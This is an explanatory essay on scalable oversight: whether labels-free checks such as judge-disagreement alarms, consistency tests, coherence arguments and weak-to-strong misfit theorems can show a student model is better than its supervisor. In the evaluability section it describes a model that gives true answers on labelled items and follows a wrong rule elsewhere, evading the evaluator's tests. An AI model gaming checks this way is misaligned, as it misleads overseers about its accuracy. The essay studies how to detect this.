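When people can't check a student's answers, they often ask other models to judge them. Disagreements also help people find out whether these judges are any good. The aunt and her nephew make 200 errors between them on their 200 disagreements, so at least one of them makes 100 or more, an error rate of at least 10% on the 1,000 photographs. If the family requires both to be right more than 90% of the time, it knows that at least one falls short.

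*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds alarms on this principle. Its worked example uses even less information, only the number of times each judge gave each answer. The user first sets a requirement, such as that each judge must be right on at least 70% of the items with each true answer. Because the answer key is unknown, a program goes through every possible count of each answer in the key and works out how many right answers each judge could have. For example, if the key contained eight ties, a judge that called only three ties could be right on at most three of the eight.

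The alarm sounds if no possible composition of the answer key would let all the judges meet the requirement, and stays silent otherwise. When it sounds, at least one judge must be falling short, assuming that every item has a right answer. If some items have none, the alarm may sound because the test itself is faulty.

Corrada-Emmanuel tries this on 25 items from MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot replies. For each pair, two judges, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, each decide whether reply a is better, reply b is better, or the two are tied.

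| Judge | Chose a | Chose b | Chose tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

An answer key for 25 items can divide them among the three answers in 351 ways. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off whenever the required accuracy is above 46%.

The counts don't support that figure. The key could have 6 items where a is better, 15 where b is better and 4 ties. The authors could then be right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. The lowest of these shares is two-thirds, so the alarm would not go off at a requirement of 50% or 60%. No other division of the 25 items allows a higher minimum, so the alarm goes off only when the requirement is above about 67%. The item-by-item counts in his earlier paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), are consistent with the same key.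 The method still works, but the alarm is less sensitive than he reports.

An alarm that uses only the judges' totals can miss a very poor judge. By Corrada-Emmanuel's count, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of human experts on only about 14% of the ties. An alarm set at 50% accuracy would not have sounded, because the totals were compatible with an answer key on which GPT-4 did much better. Totals can also hide disagreement, since two judges who each answer "a" ten times and "tie" ten times have the same totals even if they disagree on all 20 items. Corrada-Emmanuel's fuller version of the method would catch this because it compares their answers item by item.

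When the alarm sounds, it doesn't show which judge is faulty, because different judges may be at fault under different answer keys. Adding the overseer's answers as a third judge doesn't solve this, because the overseer may then be the faulty one. Knowledge from outside the test would help. If the family knew that the aunt had made at most 50 mistakes in all, they could conclude that the nephew was wrong on at least 150 of the 200 disagreements between them, and that he was therefore the worse judge.

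Corrada-Emmanuel compares these devices to smoke alarms, which warn that something is wrong but not what or where. They also can't detect an error that the judges share. If the aunt and her nephew had learned from the same faulty field guide, they could put the same poisonous mushrooms in the edible pile without setting off the alarm.

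## Why passing every check does not show that the student is better

Suppose the nephew passes every check his aunt can think of. He always puts photographs of the same mushroom in the same pile, and when she goes through their disagreements, she can't find a mistake that she is sure he made. If her own piles are equally free of contradictions, nothing in his record can prove that he is now the better sorter.

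### The supervisor may be right about everything

The permitted labellings for the 1,000 photographs are the possible answer keys that break no known rule. The true answer key is one of them, but nobody knows which.

1. The aunt's own piles break no known rule, so they are on the list too.
2. If they happen to be the true answer key, she has made no mistakes. Her nephew can't have made fewer than none, so he isn't better.
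3. Asking him more questions never takes her piles off the list, because the list depends on the rules and not on his answers.

However many checks he passes, there is still a possible answer key on which he is no better than she is, so passing them can't show that he is better. The argument doesn't depend on the number of photographs or on how well designed the checks are, so it also applies to a model that has passed a million checks.

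Nobody thinks the aunt has sorted all 1,000 mushrooms perfectly. Suppose a mycologist marked her work last year, and the family is sure that she has at least 100 of this year's photographs wrong. That removes her piles from the list, but it doesn't help her nephew much. If the two disagree on 200 photographs, she could be right about all 200 and have made 100 mistakes among the 800 on which they agree. He would then have made the same 100 mistakes and 200 more, for a total of 300.

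With N yes/no items and d disagreements, knowing how many mistakes the supervisor made proves the student better only if

supervisor's mistakes > N − d/2

For the aunt, that means more than 900 mistakes. At most 800 of them could then fall on photographs where the two agree, so at least 101 would fall on the 200 disagreements, and her nephew would be right on more than half of those. Short of such a disaster, the family needs to know something about where her mistakes are, as well as how many she made. (The theorems that do certify students assume more about where the truth can lie, or about how several judges err.)

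### When the evidence settles the comparison

The list of permitted labellings also gives a general criterion. Let the distance between two sets of answers be the number of items on which they differ. If a particular labelling is the true one, the student's distance from it is the number of mistakes the student has made, and the same goes for the supervisor. So there are three possibilities:

- The evidence certifies superiority if the student is closer than the supervisor to every permitted labelling.
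- It refutes superiority if the student is closer than the supervisor to none of them.
- It leaves the matter open if the student is closer to some but not all.

The first case can arise without any labels. Suppose that this time the supervisor is the one predicting that Argentina, Brazil and France will each win the next World Cup. One student answers no for all three teams, and another answers yes for Argentina only. Since at most one team can win, there are four permitted labellings:

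| Winner | Supervisor's mistakes | Mistakes if the student says no to all three | Mistakes if the student picks Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Another team | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The student that says no to all three makes fewer mistakes than the supervisor whoever wins, so we know before the tournament starts that it is better on these questions, even if it knows nothing about football. The student that picks Argentina breaks no rule either, but if Brazil or France wins, it only ties with the supervisor, so we can't be certain that it is better.

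This certificate is possible only because the supervisor's answers contradict each other. If the supervisor had answered no for all three teams, its answers might all have been true, and no student would have been guaranteed to do better.

The criteria for certifying and refuting that the student is better are the same with the student and the supervisor swapped, except for ties, because a student that ties with its supervisor isn't better. If the student's answers break no known rule, they may all be true, so nobody can prove that the student is worse. The same reasoning applies to the supervisor, so nobody can prove that the student is better if the supervisor's answers break no known rule.

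Logic therefore doesn't make superiority easier to refute than to certify. The one-sidedness comes from testing only the student, and only for errors, which can produce proof against the student but none in its favour. The framework of Fluri and colleagues, for instance, doesn't include testing the supervisor on the same questions. An overseer could get proof in the student's favour by checking the supervisor's answers just as hard, as in the World Cup example, or by confirming some of the student's answers, for example with formal proofs.

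### A till that charges the wrong price

A café sells coffee at 3 euros a cup, so x cups should cost 3x euros. Its new till charges 2x. The manager has forgotten the price, but she knows that the bill for x cups and the bill for y cups should add up to the bill for x + y cups:

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

The till passes this test every time, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). For example, it charges 8 euros for four cups and 10 for five, which add up to the 18 it charges for nine. But every bill except the one for zero cups is wrong.

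The café also has a waiter who knows the price but does the sums in his head and gets one bill in a hundred wrong. Each test uses three of his bills, so he fails about 3 tests in 100, while the till fails none. If the manager trusts whichever fails fewer tests, she will replace a waiter who is right 99% of the time with a till that gets every bill wrong.

One label is enough to show that the till is wrong, because a single cup costs 3 euros and the till charges 2. A label can also help show that a till is right. If a till charges the right price for one cup and satisfies the rule for all whole numbers, it must also charge the right price for two cups, since f(2) = f(1) + f(1), then for three, and so on for any order. Without the label, the rule determines only the price of zero cups, which must be zero because setting x and y to zero gives f(0) + f(0) = f(0). The rule allows any price per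 cup.

### What the linearity test establishes

The manager can't try every pair of orders, so it would help to know what a random sample of tests can show. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld answered this question in 1993 for a large family of functions. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls their paper the unofficial beginning of property testing, the study of what a tester can learn about a whole function from a few of its values.

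Their linearity test is easiest to follow with a row of 20 switches and a lamp. Some of the switches are connected to the lamp, and the rest do nothing. Flipping a connected switch turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. The lamp is off when all the switches are down, so it is on exactly when an odd number of connected switches are up.

If we write 1 for "up" and "on", 0 for "down" and "off", and set 1 + 1 = 0, the lamp's state is the sum of the positions of the connected switches. Mathematicians call this a linear function, or a parity function. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that this definition is equivalent to the café's rule, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all settings x and y of the whole row, where a switch is up in x + y if it is up in exactly one of x and y.

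Now suppose a student predicts whether the lamp is on for each of the 1,048,576 settings. To run the test once, the tester:

1. picks two settings, x and y, at random;
2. asks the student for its predictions at x, y and x + y;
3. passes the student if the first two predictions add up to the third.

A student whose predictions are exactly linear always passes. Otherwise, let ε be the smallest share of its predictions that would have to change to make them linear. Each of the three settings is random when taken alone, so each has a chance ε of landing on one of these predictions, and the student fails with probability at most 3ε. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) also states the converse, which is harder to prove, that for small ε the probability of failing is at least some fixed multiple of ε. A student whose predictions differ noticeably from every linear function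 will therefore very probably fail at least once in a long series of tests.

So a thousand passes show that the student's predictions almost exactly follow some linear function, but not which one. There is a linear function for every possible wiring, more than a million in all, and a student that follows any of them passes every time.

Any two wirings give different results on exactly half of the settings, so a student with a wrong wiring is right on only about half of them, while a student with the right wiring is right on almost all. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of the settings, the student is either far better than the supervisor or far worse, and no number of passed checks can show which.

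Passing every check does not show that the student is better, but a few labels can. Each randomly chosen label has about an even chance of exposing a student with the wrong wiring, so the chance that ten labels all fail to expose it is less than one in a thousand. This works only if the student had not seen those labels before its predictions were final.

### Why an evaluator needs a minimum number of labels

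Developers often can't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the labels, because large models train on much of the internet and test answers leak. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn in that case. In the paper's setup, Lauren builds any model she likes, and Evelyn has to estimate its error rate. Both have the same labelled items.

If Evelyn sees only the model's answers to those labelled items, she can succeed only when a fairly small set of items covers nearly everything people will ask. A transit company's chatbot may come close, since many passengers ask what a monthly pass costs, and it doesn't matter to them whether the model memorised the answer. For more varied tasks, Lauren could build one model that is right everywhere and another that is right only on the labelled items, and Evelyn couldn't tell which she had.

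Evelyn does better if she can ask the model new questions, even if she doesn't know the answers. But Talwar proves that she still needs a minimum number of labels, however many unlabelled questions she asks. To see why, suppose Lauren and Evelyn know that the lamp's behaviour is linear and have labels for 19 settings. Each label rules out at most half of the wirings still possible, so at least two remain after all 19.

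When exactly two wirings remain, Lauren picks one at random and builds a model that follows it perfectly. The model's error rate is zero if she picked the true wiring and 50% if she didn't. Evelyn can ask for the model's prediction at all 1,048,576 settings, but she learns only which wiring Lauren picked, not whether it is the true one. If she reports an error rate of 25%, she is off by 25 percentage points either way.

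Evelyn is in the same position as the aunt, because an answer key that would change her verdict is still on the list. In general, the minimum number of labels depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of items for which the possible truths include every combination of answers. For the 20 switches it is 20, because the lamp could respond in any combination when Evelyn raises each switch on its own.

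Even with plenty of labels, Evelyn can accept a bad model if she only compares its answers with the labels and then runs the linearity test. Talwar describes a model that passes both checks but is wrong about half the time. It passes the comparison because it gives the true answer at every labelled setting. Everywhere else it follows a different wiring, and it gets past the linearity test because the labelled settings are such a tiny share of the million that random tests will hardly ever land on one.

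Self-correction, another of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's inventions, exposes this model. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that a program which passes a test of this kind can then have its remaining errors corrected. To correct the prediction at a setting x, Evelyn picks another setting r at random and computes

corrected prediction at x = f(x + r) + f(r)

If f is exactly linear, this equals f(x), because the two copies of f(r) cancel. But Evelyn never asks about x itself, and x + r and r are each random on their own, so she rarely gets a memorised answer. When she does this for the labelled settings, she gets the predictions of the wiring that the model follows everywhere else. With enough labels, any wrong wiring will disagree with about half of them.

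Talwar shows that with d switches, Evelyn can estimate a nearly linear model's error rate to within about α using a number of labels roughly proportional to d/α². The method works for any set of predictions, so she could also apply it to the supervisor's and compare the two error rates.

Self-correction can't make up for missing labels, because it only recovers the rule that the model mostly follows. Suppose the café's till has a faulty key that rings up seven cups as 50 euros. The manager could subtract the bill for ten cups from the bill for seventeen and get 14 euros. That agrees with the till's other bills, which charge 2 euros a cup, but the correct price is 3 euros a cup, so seven cups should cost 21.

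Talwar's method also requires the truth to belong to a known family of functions. If a loose connection makes the lamp behave nonlinearly, Evelyn's estimate has no guarantee. The paper covers parity functions, functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, and some polynomials. Nobody has shown that the edibility of mushrooms or the soundness of legal judgments belongs to such a family.

With that many labels, Evelyn could in principle work out the wiring herself, so it is unclear why she needs the model. Talwar replies that she may want to evaluate a model that people already use for many tasks, and that training another can be expensive. Also, if a small share of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that finding the wiring takes an impractical amount of computation, while evaluating a model remains quick. These are good reasons to evaluate a model, but they are little help to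 an overseer who cannot get the labels.

Structure can greatly reduce the number of labels an overseer needs. The lamp has more than a million settings, but 20 well-chosen labels determine the answers for all of them, and one label determines the café's endless price list. The overseer still needs at least one label if the rules permit two answer keys, one favouring the student and the other the supervisor. The rules always permit this when the student and supervisor disagree and neither breaks a rule, because either one's answers could then be the key.

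### Dijkstra's bugs and Popper's swans

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a similar principle for software in *On the reliability of programs*. He wrote that testing is a very effective way to find out that a program has bugs, but can never prove that it has none. His example was a computer at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. It could do 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, so trying all 2⁵⁴ possible ones would have taken about 30,000 years.

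Unlike the aunt, Dijkstra's testers knew what the products should be, so each correct multiplication confirmed one answer. Passing a consistency check doesn't confirm any answers. Dijkstra proposed studying how a mechanism works inside to show that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too. He hoped that this might reduce the number of test cases for software to zero. But this requires an exact definition of the right answer and a program that people can follow step by step, and someone overseeing a large neural network rarely has both.

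The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on a similar asymmetry. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he points out that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single observation can contradict a universal statement. "The student is always right" is a universal statement, so one failed check refutes it, but no number of passed checks can prove it.

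The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists, which one example can prove but a failed search can't disprove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false because a unicorn might be somewhere nobody has looked. Similarly, one violation proves that a student is wrong somewhere, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't.

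The claim that the student is better than its supervisor fits neither pattern, because it compares how many mistakes each makes. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a thousand mistakes by the student don't refute this claim if the supervisor has made two thousand. The obstacle is the lack of labels, not the logical form of the claim, since the family could settle it either way by counting mistakes if they had the true answers. They lack labels because the aunt can't always see whether a mushroom is poisonous, whereas anyone can see what colour a swan is.

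In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper concedes that refutation isn't final either, because a theory's defenders can always say that the experimental results are unreliable. A student's defenders can likewise blame a violation on a badly worded question, and sometimes they will be right.

He also went further than the argument here requires, denying that passed tests could make a theory even probable. The argument about the aunt's piles shows only that her nephew's clean record can't prove that he is better. It leaves open whether the record makes this more likely.

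## Proofs of superiority that assume the truth lies in a known set

To prove without labels that a student is better than its supervisor, an overseer has to rule out every answer key on which the supervisor does at least as well. Some theorems rule these out by assuming that the truth lies in a known set and that the supervisor's answers lie outside it. They mostly concern numerical answers, such as probabilities or prices, and usually use squared error, which counts one large miss more than several small ones.

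Suppose a supervisor gives a 0.7 chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 0.5 chance that it won't. These add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1. Probabilities that obey the rules of probability are called coherent, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. To score a pair, we compare each probability with 1 if its statement comes true and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains, the supervisor's squared error is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34.

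| Chance of rain, chance of no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: 0.7, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Nearest coherent pair: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Another coherent pair: 0.1, 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

A student that assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain has an error 0.02 lower than the supervisor's whether or not it rains, so we know the evening before that it will do better. Assigning 0.1 and 0.9 is just as coherent, but if it rains, the student's error is almost five times the supervisor's. Among coherent pairs, only those that put the chance of rain between about 0.588 and 0.608 beat the supervisor in both cases.

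If a meteorologist has seen the radar and gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, they fall outside that range. She may be by far the best forecaster, but we can't show that from the supervisor's contradiction.

### Why the nearest coherent answers are more accurate

We can plot each pair of forecasts as a point, with the chance of rain on one axis and the chance of no rain on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from certain rain to certain no rain. The supervisor's pair lies off this line, and its squared error is its squared distance from the endpoint that matches the actual weather.

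The shortest way from the supervisor's pair to the line meets it at a right angle, at 0.6 and 0.4. This point, the supervisor's pair and the true end of the line form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

supervisor's squared error = squared distance to the line + nearest pair's squared error

The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the lead in the table.

With more questions, the coherent answers fill a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The point of the set nearest to the supervisor's answers is their projection. Stand at the projection and look towards the supervisor's answers and towards the truth. The angle between the two directions can't be less than 90 degrees. If it were, a small step towards the truth would stay inside the set and bring us closer to the supervisor's answers, but the projection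 is already the closest point. With an angle of 90 degrees or more, the equation becomes an inequality:

supervisor's squared error ≥ squared distance to the set + projection's squared error

The projection therefore beats the supervisor by at least the squared distance between them, whatever the truth is.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti presented this result as a game. A player receives a dollar, reports some probabilities, and later pays back part of the dollar according to their squared error. A player who reports incoherent probabilities could always have kept more of the money by reporting certain coherent ones instead. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) argues that incoherent beliefs are flawed even when no money is at stake, because some coherent alternative is more accurate in every possible world. It also extends the result to a wider family of accuracy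 measures.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report what they really believe. They also proved the converse, that no forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome. (Continuity turns out to be more than the proof needs, as Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, has shown.)

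Whether a student is certain to beat the supervisor depends on the scoring rule. If we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, which is not a proper rule, the supervisor's 0.7 and 0.5 are off by 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 is off by the same amounts, so it no longer has a certain lead, and neither does any other pair. Under the logarithmic rule, which is proper, the winning range runs from about 0.592 to 0.613. A student that says 0.61 is then sure to beat the supervisor by the logarithmic rule but not by squared error, and the reverse is true for a student that says 0.59. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) notes that the theorem allows this, since different measures may favour different replacements for the same incoherent beliefs.

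### How large a guaranteed lead can be

Write s for the supervisor's answers, t for the student's and y for the truth, each as a list of numbers, and |s − y|² for the squared distance between two lists. The student's lead is

|s − y|² − |t − y|² = |s|² − |t|² − 2y·(s − t)

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up. The square of y has cancelled, so the lead at the average of two possible truths is the average of the two leads. (Predd and colleagues use the same property to prove that coherent forecasts are unbeatable.)

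Now suppose the student leads by at least L for every possible truth. The formula must then also give at least L for every weighted average of possible truths. The supervisor's projection, p, is one of these averages, because the coherent answers are exactly the weighted averages of the possible truths. Putting p in place of y gives

L ≤ |s − p|² − |t − p|² ≤ |s − p|²

Under squared error, coherence alone can't guarantee that a student beats its supervisor by more than the supervisor's squared distance from the nearest coherent answers. Only a student that gives those nearest answers, the projection, reaches this limit. The limit is zero if the supervisor is already coherent.

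An example from Predd and colleagues has two events of which one can't happen without the other, as Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. Let the supervisor give winning 0.95 and surviving 0.55, and compare two coherent students:

| Outcome | Supervisor: 0.95, 0.55 | Student: 0.6, 0.9 | Projection: 0.75, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina wins the World Cup | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
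| It survives the group but doesn't win | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| It goes out in the group stage | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

Both students beat the supervisor in every outcome. The student that predicts 0.6 and 0.9 is far ahead in the most likely outcome, but its guaranteed lead is only 0.035. The projection has a guaranteed lead of 0.08, the largest possible.

The limit can be large if the supervisor's answers are incoherent enough. Suppose the supervisor gives each of ten candidates a 0.3 chance of winning an election that exactly one of them will win. The nearest coherent answer gives each candidate a 0.1 chance, which cuts the total squared error from 1.30 to 0.90 whoever wins.

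But the supervisor could have made all or part of the same correction by arithmetic alone. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* recounts Julia Staffel's result that some move towards coherence is always guaranteed to improve accuracy. In the weather example, moving only halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, secures 0.015 of the available 0.02 improvement. A guaranteed lead of this kind comes from correcting the supervisor's arithmetic, so it is no reason to think that the student knows more about the world, or to trust it on questions where the supervisor was coherent.

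### Better probabilities can mean more mistakes

A lower squared error is also not the same as a lower error rate. Suppose the aunt has three photographs that she knows show the same mushroom, and she puts the chance that it is edible at 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Her nephew gives the same number for all three, and the closest he can get to her answers is 0.4 each time. If the mushroom is edible, her total squared error is 1.32 and his is 1.08. If it is poisonous, hers is 0.72 and his is 0.48, so his error is 0.24 lower in both cases.

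The family, however, has to decide what to eat, and it treats anything above 0.5 as edible. If the mushroom is edible, the aunt has misjudged one photograph and her nephew all three. If it is poisonous, she has misjudged two and he has misjudged none. The nephew is sure to have the lower squared error, but he may have the higher error rate. An overseer therefore can't rely on a theorem about squared error alone to show that a student's yes/no answers are better than its supervisor's.

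### The misfit theorem

Logic alone leaves many possible truths. If an overseer can assume that the truth lies in a smaller set, more supervisors fall outside that set, and the student's guaranteed lead over its supervisor can grow. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) assume that the truth lies in the set of everything the student could learn to output.

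In the earlier café example, the manager has forgotten the price of coffee. A new waiter tells her that one cup costs 5 euros and that two cups also cost 5. The student is a program that can only produce price lists with a fixed price per cup. The list closest to the waiter's figures is 3 euros a cup, so the program gives 3 euros for one cup and 6 for two. These prices differ from the waiter's by 2 euros and 1 euro, and the average of the squared differences is 2.5. This average, taken between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels, is called the misfit.

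If the café really charges a fixed price per cup, the program is better than the waiter whatever that price is. At 2 euros a cup, the true bills are 2 and 4, so the waiter's average squared error is 5 and the program's is 2.5. At 4 euros a cup, the true bills are 4 and 8, and the errors are the same. The program's error is lower by 2.5 in both cases, which equals the misfit, and the same is true at any other fixed price.

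In general, the theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

and it has three conditions:

1. The student's class, meaning all the rules it could learn, is convex, so that a weighted average of two rules in the class is also in it.
2. The class contains the truth.
3. The student is the rule in the class that fits the supervisor's labels best, over all the items it may face.

The proof uses the triangle from the weather forecast example, with the student's class in place of the set of coherent answers. Training makes the student the projection of the supervisor onto the class. The truth also lies in the class, so the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth is therefore at least the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and supervisor. In other words, the misfit comes from the part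 of the supervisor's labels that the student couldn't reproduce. If the student could have reproduced the truth, that part must be error.

Convexity is often a reasonable assumption. Developers commonly freeze most of a network, which turns each input into a list of features, and train only a last layer that takes a weighted sum of them. Averaging two such sums gives another, so these models form a convex set. The theorem also holds whatever errors the supervisor makes.

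Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 artificial tasks whose true answers they could compute. The supervisor used features from a two-layer network, and the student used features from an eight-layer one. They trained the supervisor on the true answers and the student on the supervisor's answers, then plotted the student's lead over the supervisor against its misfit. The lead and the misfit were almost equal, whether they gave the student the true features or had it learn its own.

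They found a similar pattern with real molecules, where the models predicted properties such as solubility. On one of these datasets, Lipop, they compared eight students trained by different supervisors. Under the theorem, the supervisor's error minus the misfit is an upper limit on the student's error, and they calculated this limit for each student. The student with the lowest limit, 0.90, was the most accurate, but its error was 1.07. On average, all eight students exceeded their limits, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The exact theorem therefore doesn't hold for these students, presumably because they couldn't represent the truth perfectly or saw too few examples. An overseer without labels could measure the misfit but couldn't calculate the limits, because they also depend on the supervisor's true error.

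### When the student cannot represent the truth

Suppose the café gives the second cup free. Then the waiter was right that one cup costs 5 euros and that two cups also cost 5. The program still learns 3 euros a cup and its misfit is still 2.5, but its error is now 2.5 larger than the waiter's.

In a simpler example of the problem, a supervisor's answer to a question is 2. The student can't give an answer above 1, so after training its answer is 1, and the misfit is 1.

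| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In all three cases, the overseer sees the supervisor output 2 and the student output 1. If the truth is 0.5, the theorem applies and the student's improvement over the supervisor is even larger than the misfit between them. If the truth is 2, the supervisor is correct but the student cannot output 2, so the same misfit measures what the student failed to learn.

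The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, because the student stays ahead as long as the truth is below 1.5, halfway between the two answers. The angle argument extends this to any convex class. If the truth lies within a distance ρ of the class, then

student's lead ≥ misfit − 2ρ√misfit

so the student is better whenever ρ is less than half of √misfit, its own distance from the supervisor. Li and Cai derive the same condition for students whose class consists of weighted sums, and point out that an outside bound of this kind can settle the comparison without labels. It is the most useful form of the theorem for an overseer, since "the truth is roughly within this student's reach" is easier to defend than "the truth is exactly within it". But somebody still has to supply ρ, and neither model's answers contain it.

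Labels would help to estimate it. One can train the student on true answers and see how much error remains, as Burns and colleagues did with their ceiling models. The results don't suggest that ρ is usually negligible. The largest student of Uzunoğlu and colleagues still got 13% of its answers wrong after training on true labels. (It may have had too little training, so this doesn't strictly prove that the truth was out of reach.)

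Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that allows for a truth slightly outside the class and for a limited number of examples. The allowance for limited examples shrinks only with the fourth root of their number, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples.

Their most informative experiment for an overseer reverses the roles, with the eight-layer network supervising the two-layer one. The supervisor's labels were then nearly true, and the student was too crude to match them. The student did worse than its supervisor by about the amount of its misfit, whereas in the original experiment it had done better by about that amount.

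Size is the property that an overseer can most easily check, but making the student the larger model does not always avoid this. When the researchers cut the data for learning features from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the roles reversed even though the eight-layer network was again the student. With so little data, the simpler network had learned better features.

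### Versions with weaker assumptions

The original theorem covers numerical predictions and squared error, but many practical tasks involve choosing between categories. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to a large family of error measures, including cross-entropy, the usual measure for training classifiers. They still assume that the class is convex and contains the truth.

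Classifiers tend to break the convexity condition, because averaging the outputs of two classifiers usually gives outputs that no single classifier of the same kind could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this by training a weighted mixture of many classifiers on the same features. This adds an error term that shrinks as the mixture grows, and in their experiments the gain followed the misfit closely with mixtures of about 100. Their method also swaps the student and supervisor in the usual training formula, so the result doesn't cover students trained in the usual way. As with squared error, a student can have lower cross-entropy than its supervisor and still give more wrong answers.

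Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, make neither assumption. They consider all the supervisors and students that training might have produced, and compare the average errors of the two groups. The proof uses the fact that the average of several different predictions has a lower squared error than those predictions have on average. If one supervisor predicts 1, another predicts 3 and the student predicts 2, the student's squared error is 1 lower than the supervisors' average, whatever the true value is. If the true value is 10, for example, the supervisors' squared errors are 81 and 49, which average 65, and the student's is 64.

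However, the student beats the typical supervisor, and it may not beat the particular one an overseer has. For example, if the truth is 3, one of the two supervisors is exactly right and the student isn't.

A real student also rarely equals the average of the supervisors that could have trained it, so the inequality needs a correction:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + correction

The correction depends on the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from the average supervisor. Xu and colleagues show that in one mathematical model, a form of linear regression with a sufficiently large student, the correction vanishes while the misfit doesn't, so the student is better on average. Outside such models, an overseer doesn't know either distance. The first requires labels, and the second requires the average supervisor, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge generally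 can't be computed. They suggest approximating it with a group of supervisors. Their result explains why students might often outperform their supervisors, without assuming that the student can represent the truth, but it doesn't give an overseer a number to compare with the misfit.

### Choosing a supervisor for a student

Li and Cai show why training a student on the most accurate of several supervisors can go wrong. Suppose coffee costs 3 euros a cup, so the true bills for one and two cups are 3 and 6 euros. One waiter says 5 and 5, and another says 4 and 8. Both have an average squared error of 2.5. A program that learns a fixed price per cup from the first waiter charges 3 euros, which is exactly right, because no fixed price could reproduce his mistake. A program that learns from the second charges 4 euros and reproduces his mistake in full.

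For students of this kind, the student's lead over its supervisor exactly equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't reproduce, minus the error the student would make even with true labels. With a fixed price per cup, the second amount is zero and this reduces to the misfit theorem.

Knowing that the student can represent the truth doesn't show which supervisor to choose. The manager can work out from the misfits that the first program beats its waiter by 2.5 and that the second does only as well as its waiter. But if coffee costs 4 euros a cup, the second waiter and his program are both perfect, while the first program is wrong. Which program is better depends on the price, which she has forgotten.

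If the truth may lie outside the known set, even whether one student is better than its supervisor is unsettled. Li and Cai's pair of worlds with identical unlabelled data can be built from just three coin tosses. Each coin scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the three scores are A, B and C. The supervisor answers 2A + B + C. The student can't use C, so it learns 2A + B, and its misfit is 1.

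| Truth | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/2 + C | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −A/2 − C | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The supervisor uses C correctly in one world and backwards in the other, while the student ignores it in both, so the student is worse than the supervisor in the first world and better in the second. Even if the overseer tosses the coins a million times and records every answer from both models, the records will look the same in both worlds. Any method that decides without labels whether the student is better, even a randomized one, must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

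Knowing more about the supervisors can narrow down what the truth could be. If the overseer knew the exact rule by which each supervisor had learned from the truth, she could work backwards from its answers to part of the truth. Anything no supervisor could have learned would stay hidden, and she could be sure of every student's lead over its supervisor only if the students' answers didn't involve it. Li and Cai also consider an assumption about how the errors of several supervisors are related, which helps in choosing between supervisors but doesn't settle whether a student beats the one that trained it. They write that these conditions are "not verifiable from unlabeled data", and that language models used as supervisors don't come with such exact rules.

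The remaining option is to collect some labels. Halving the size of the lead roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell whether it is positive. In Li and Cai's simulations, it took 175 labels to get the sign right for both of two unrelated supervisors with 90% probability, and 749 to get it right for all 256 unrelated supervisors. All their experiments use artificial data, so these numbers don't indicate how many labels a real task would need.

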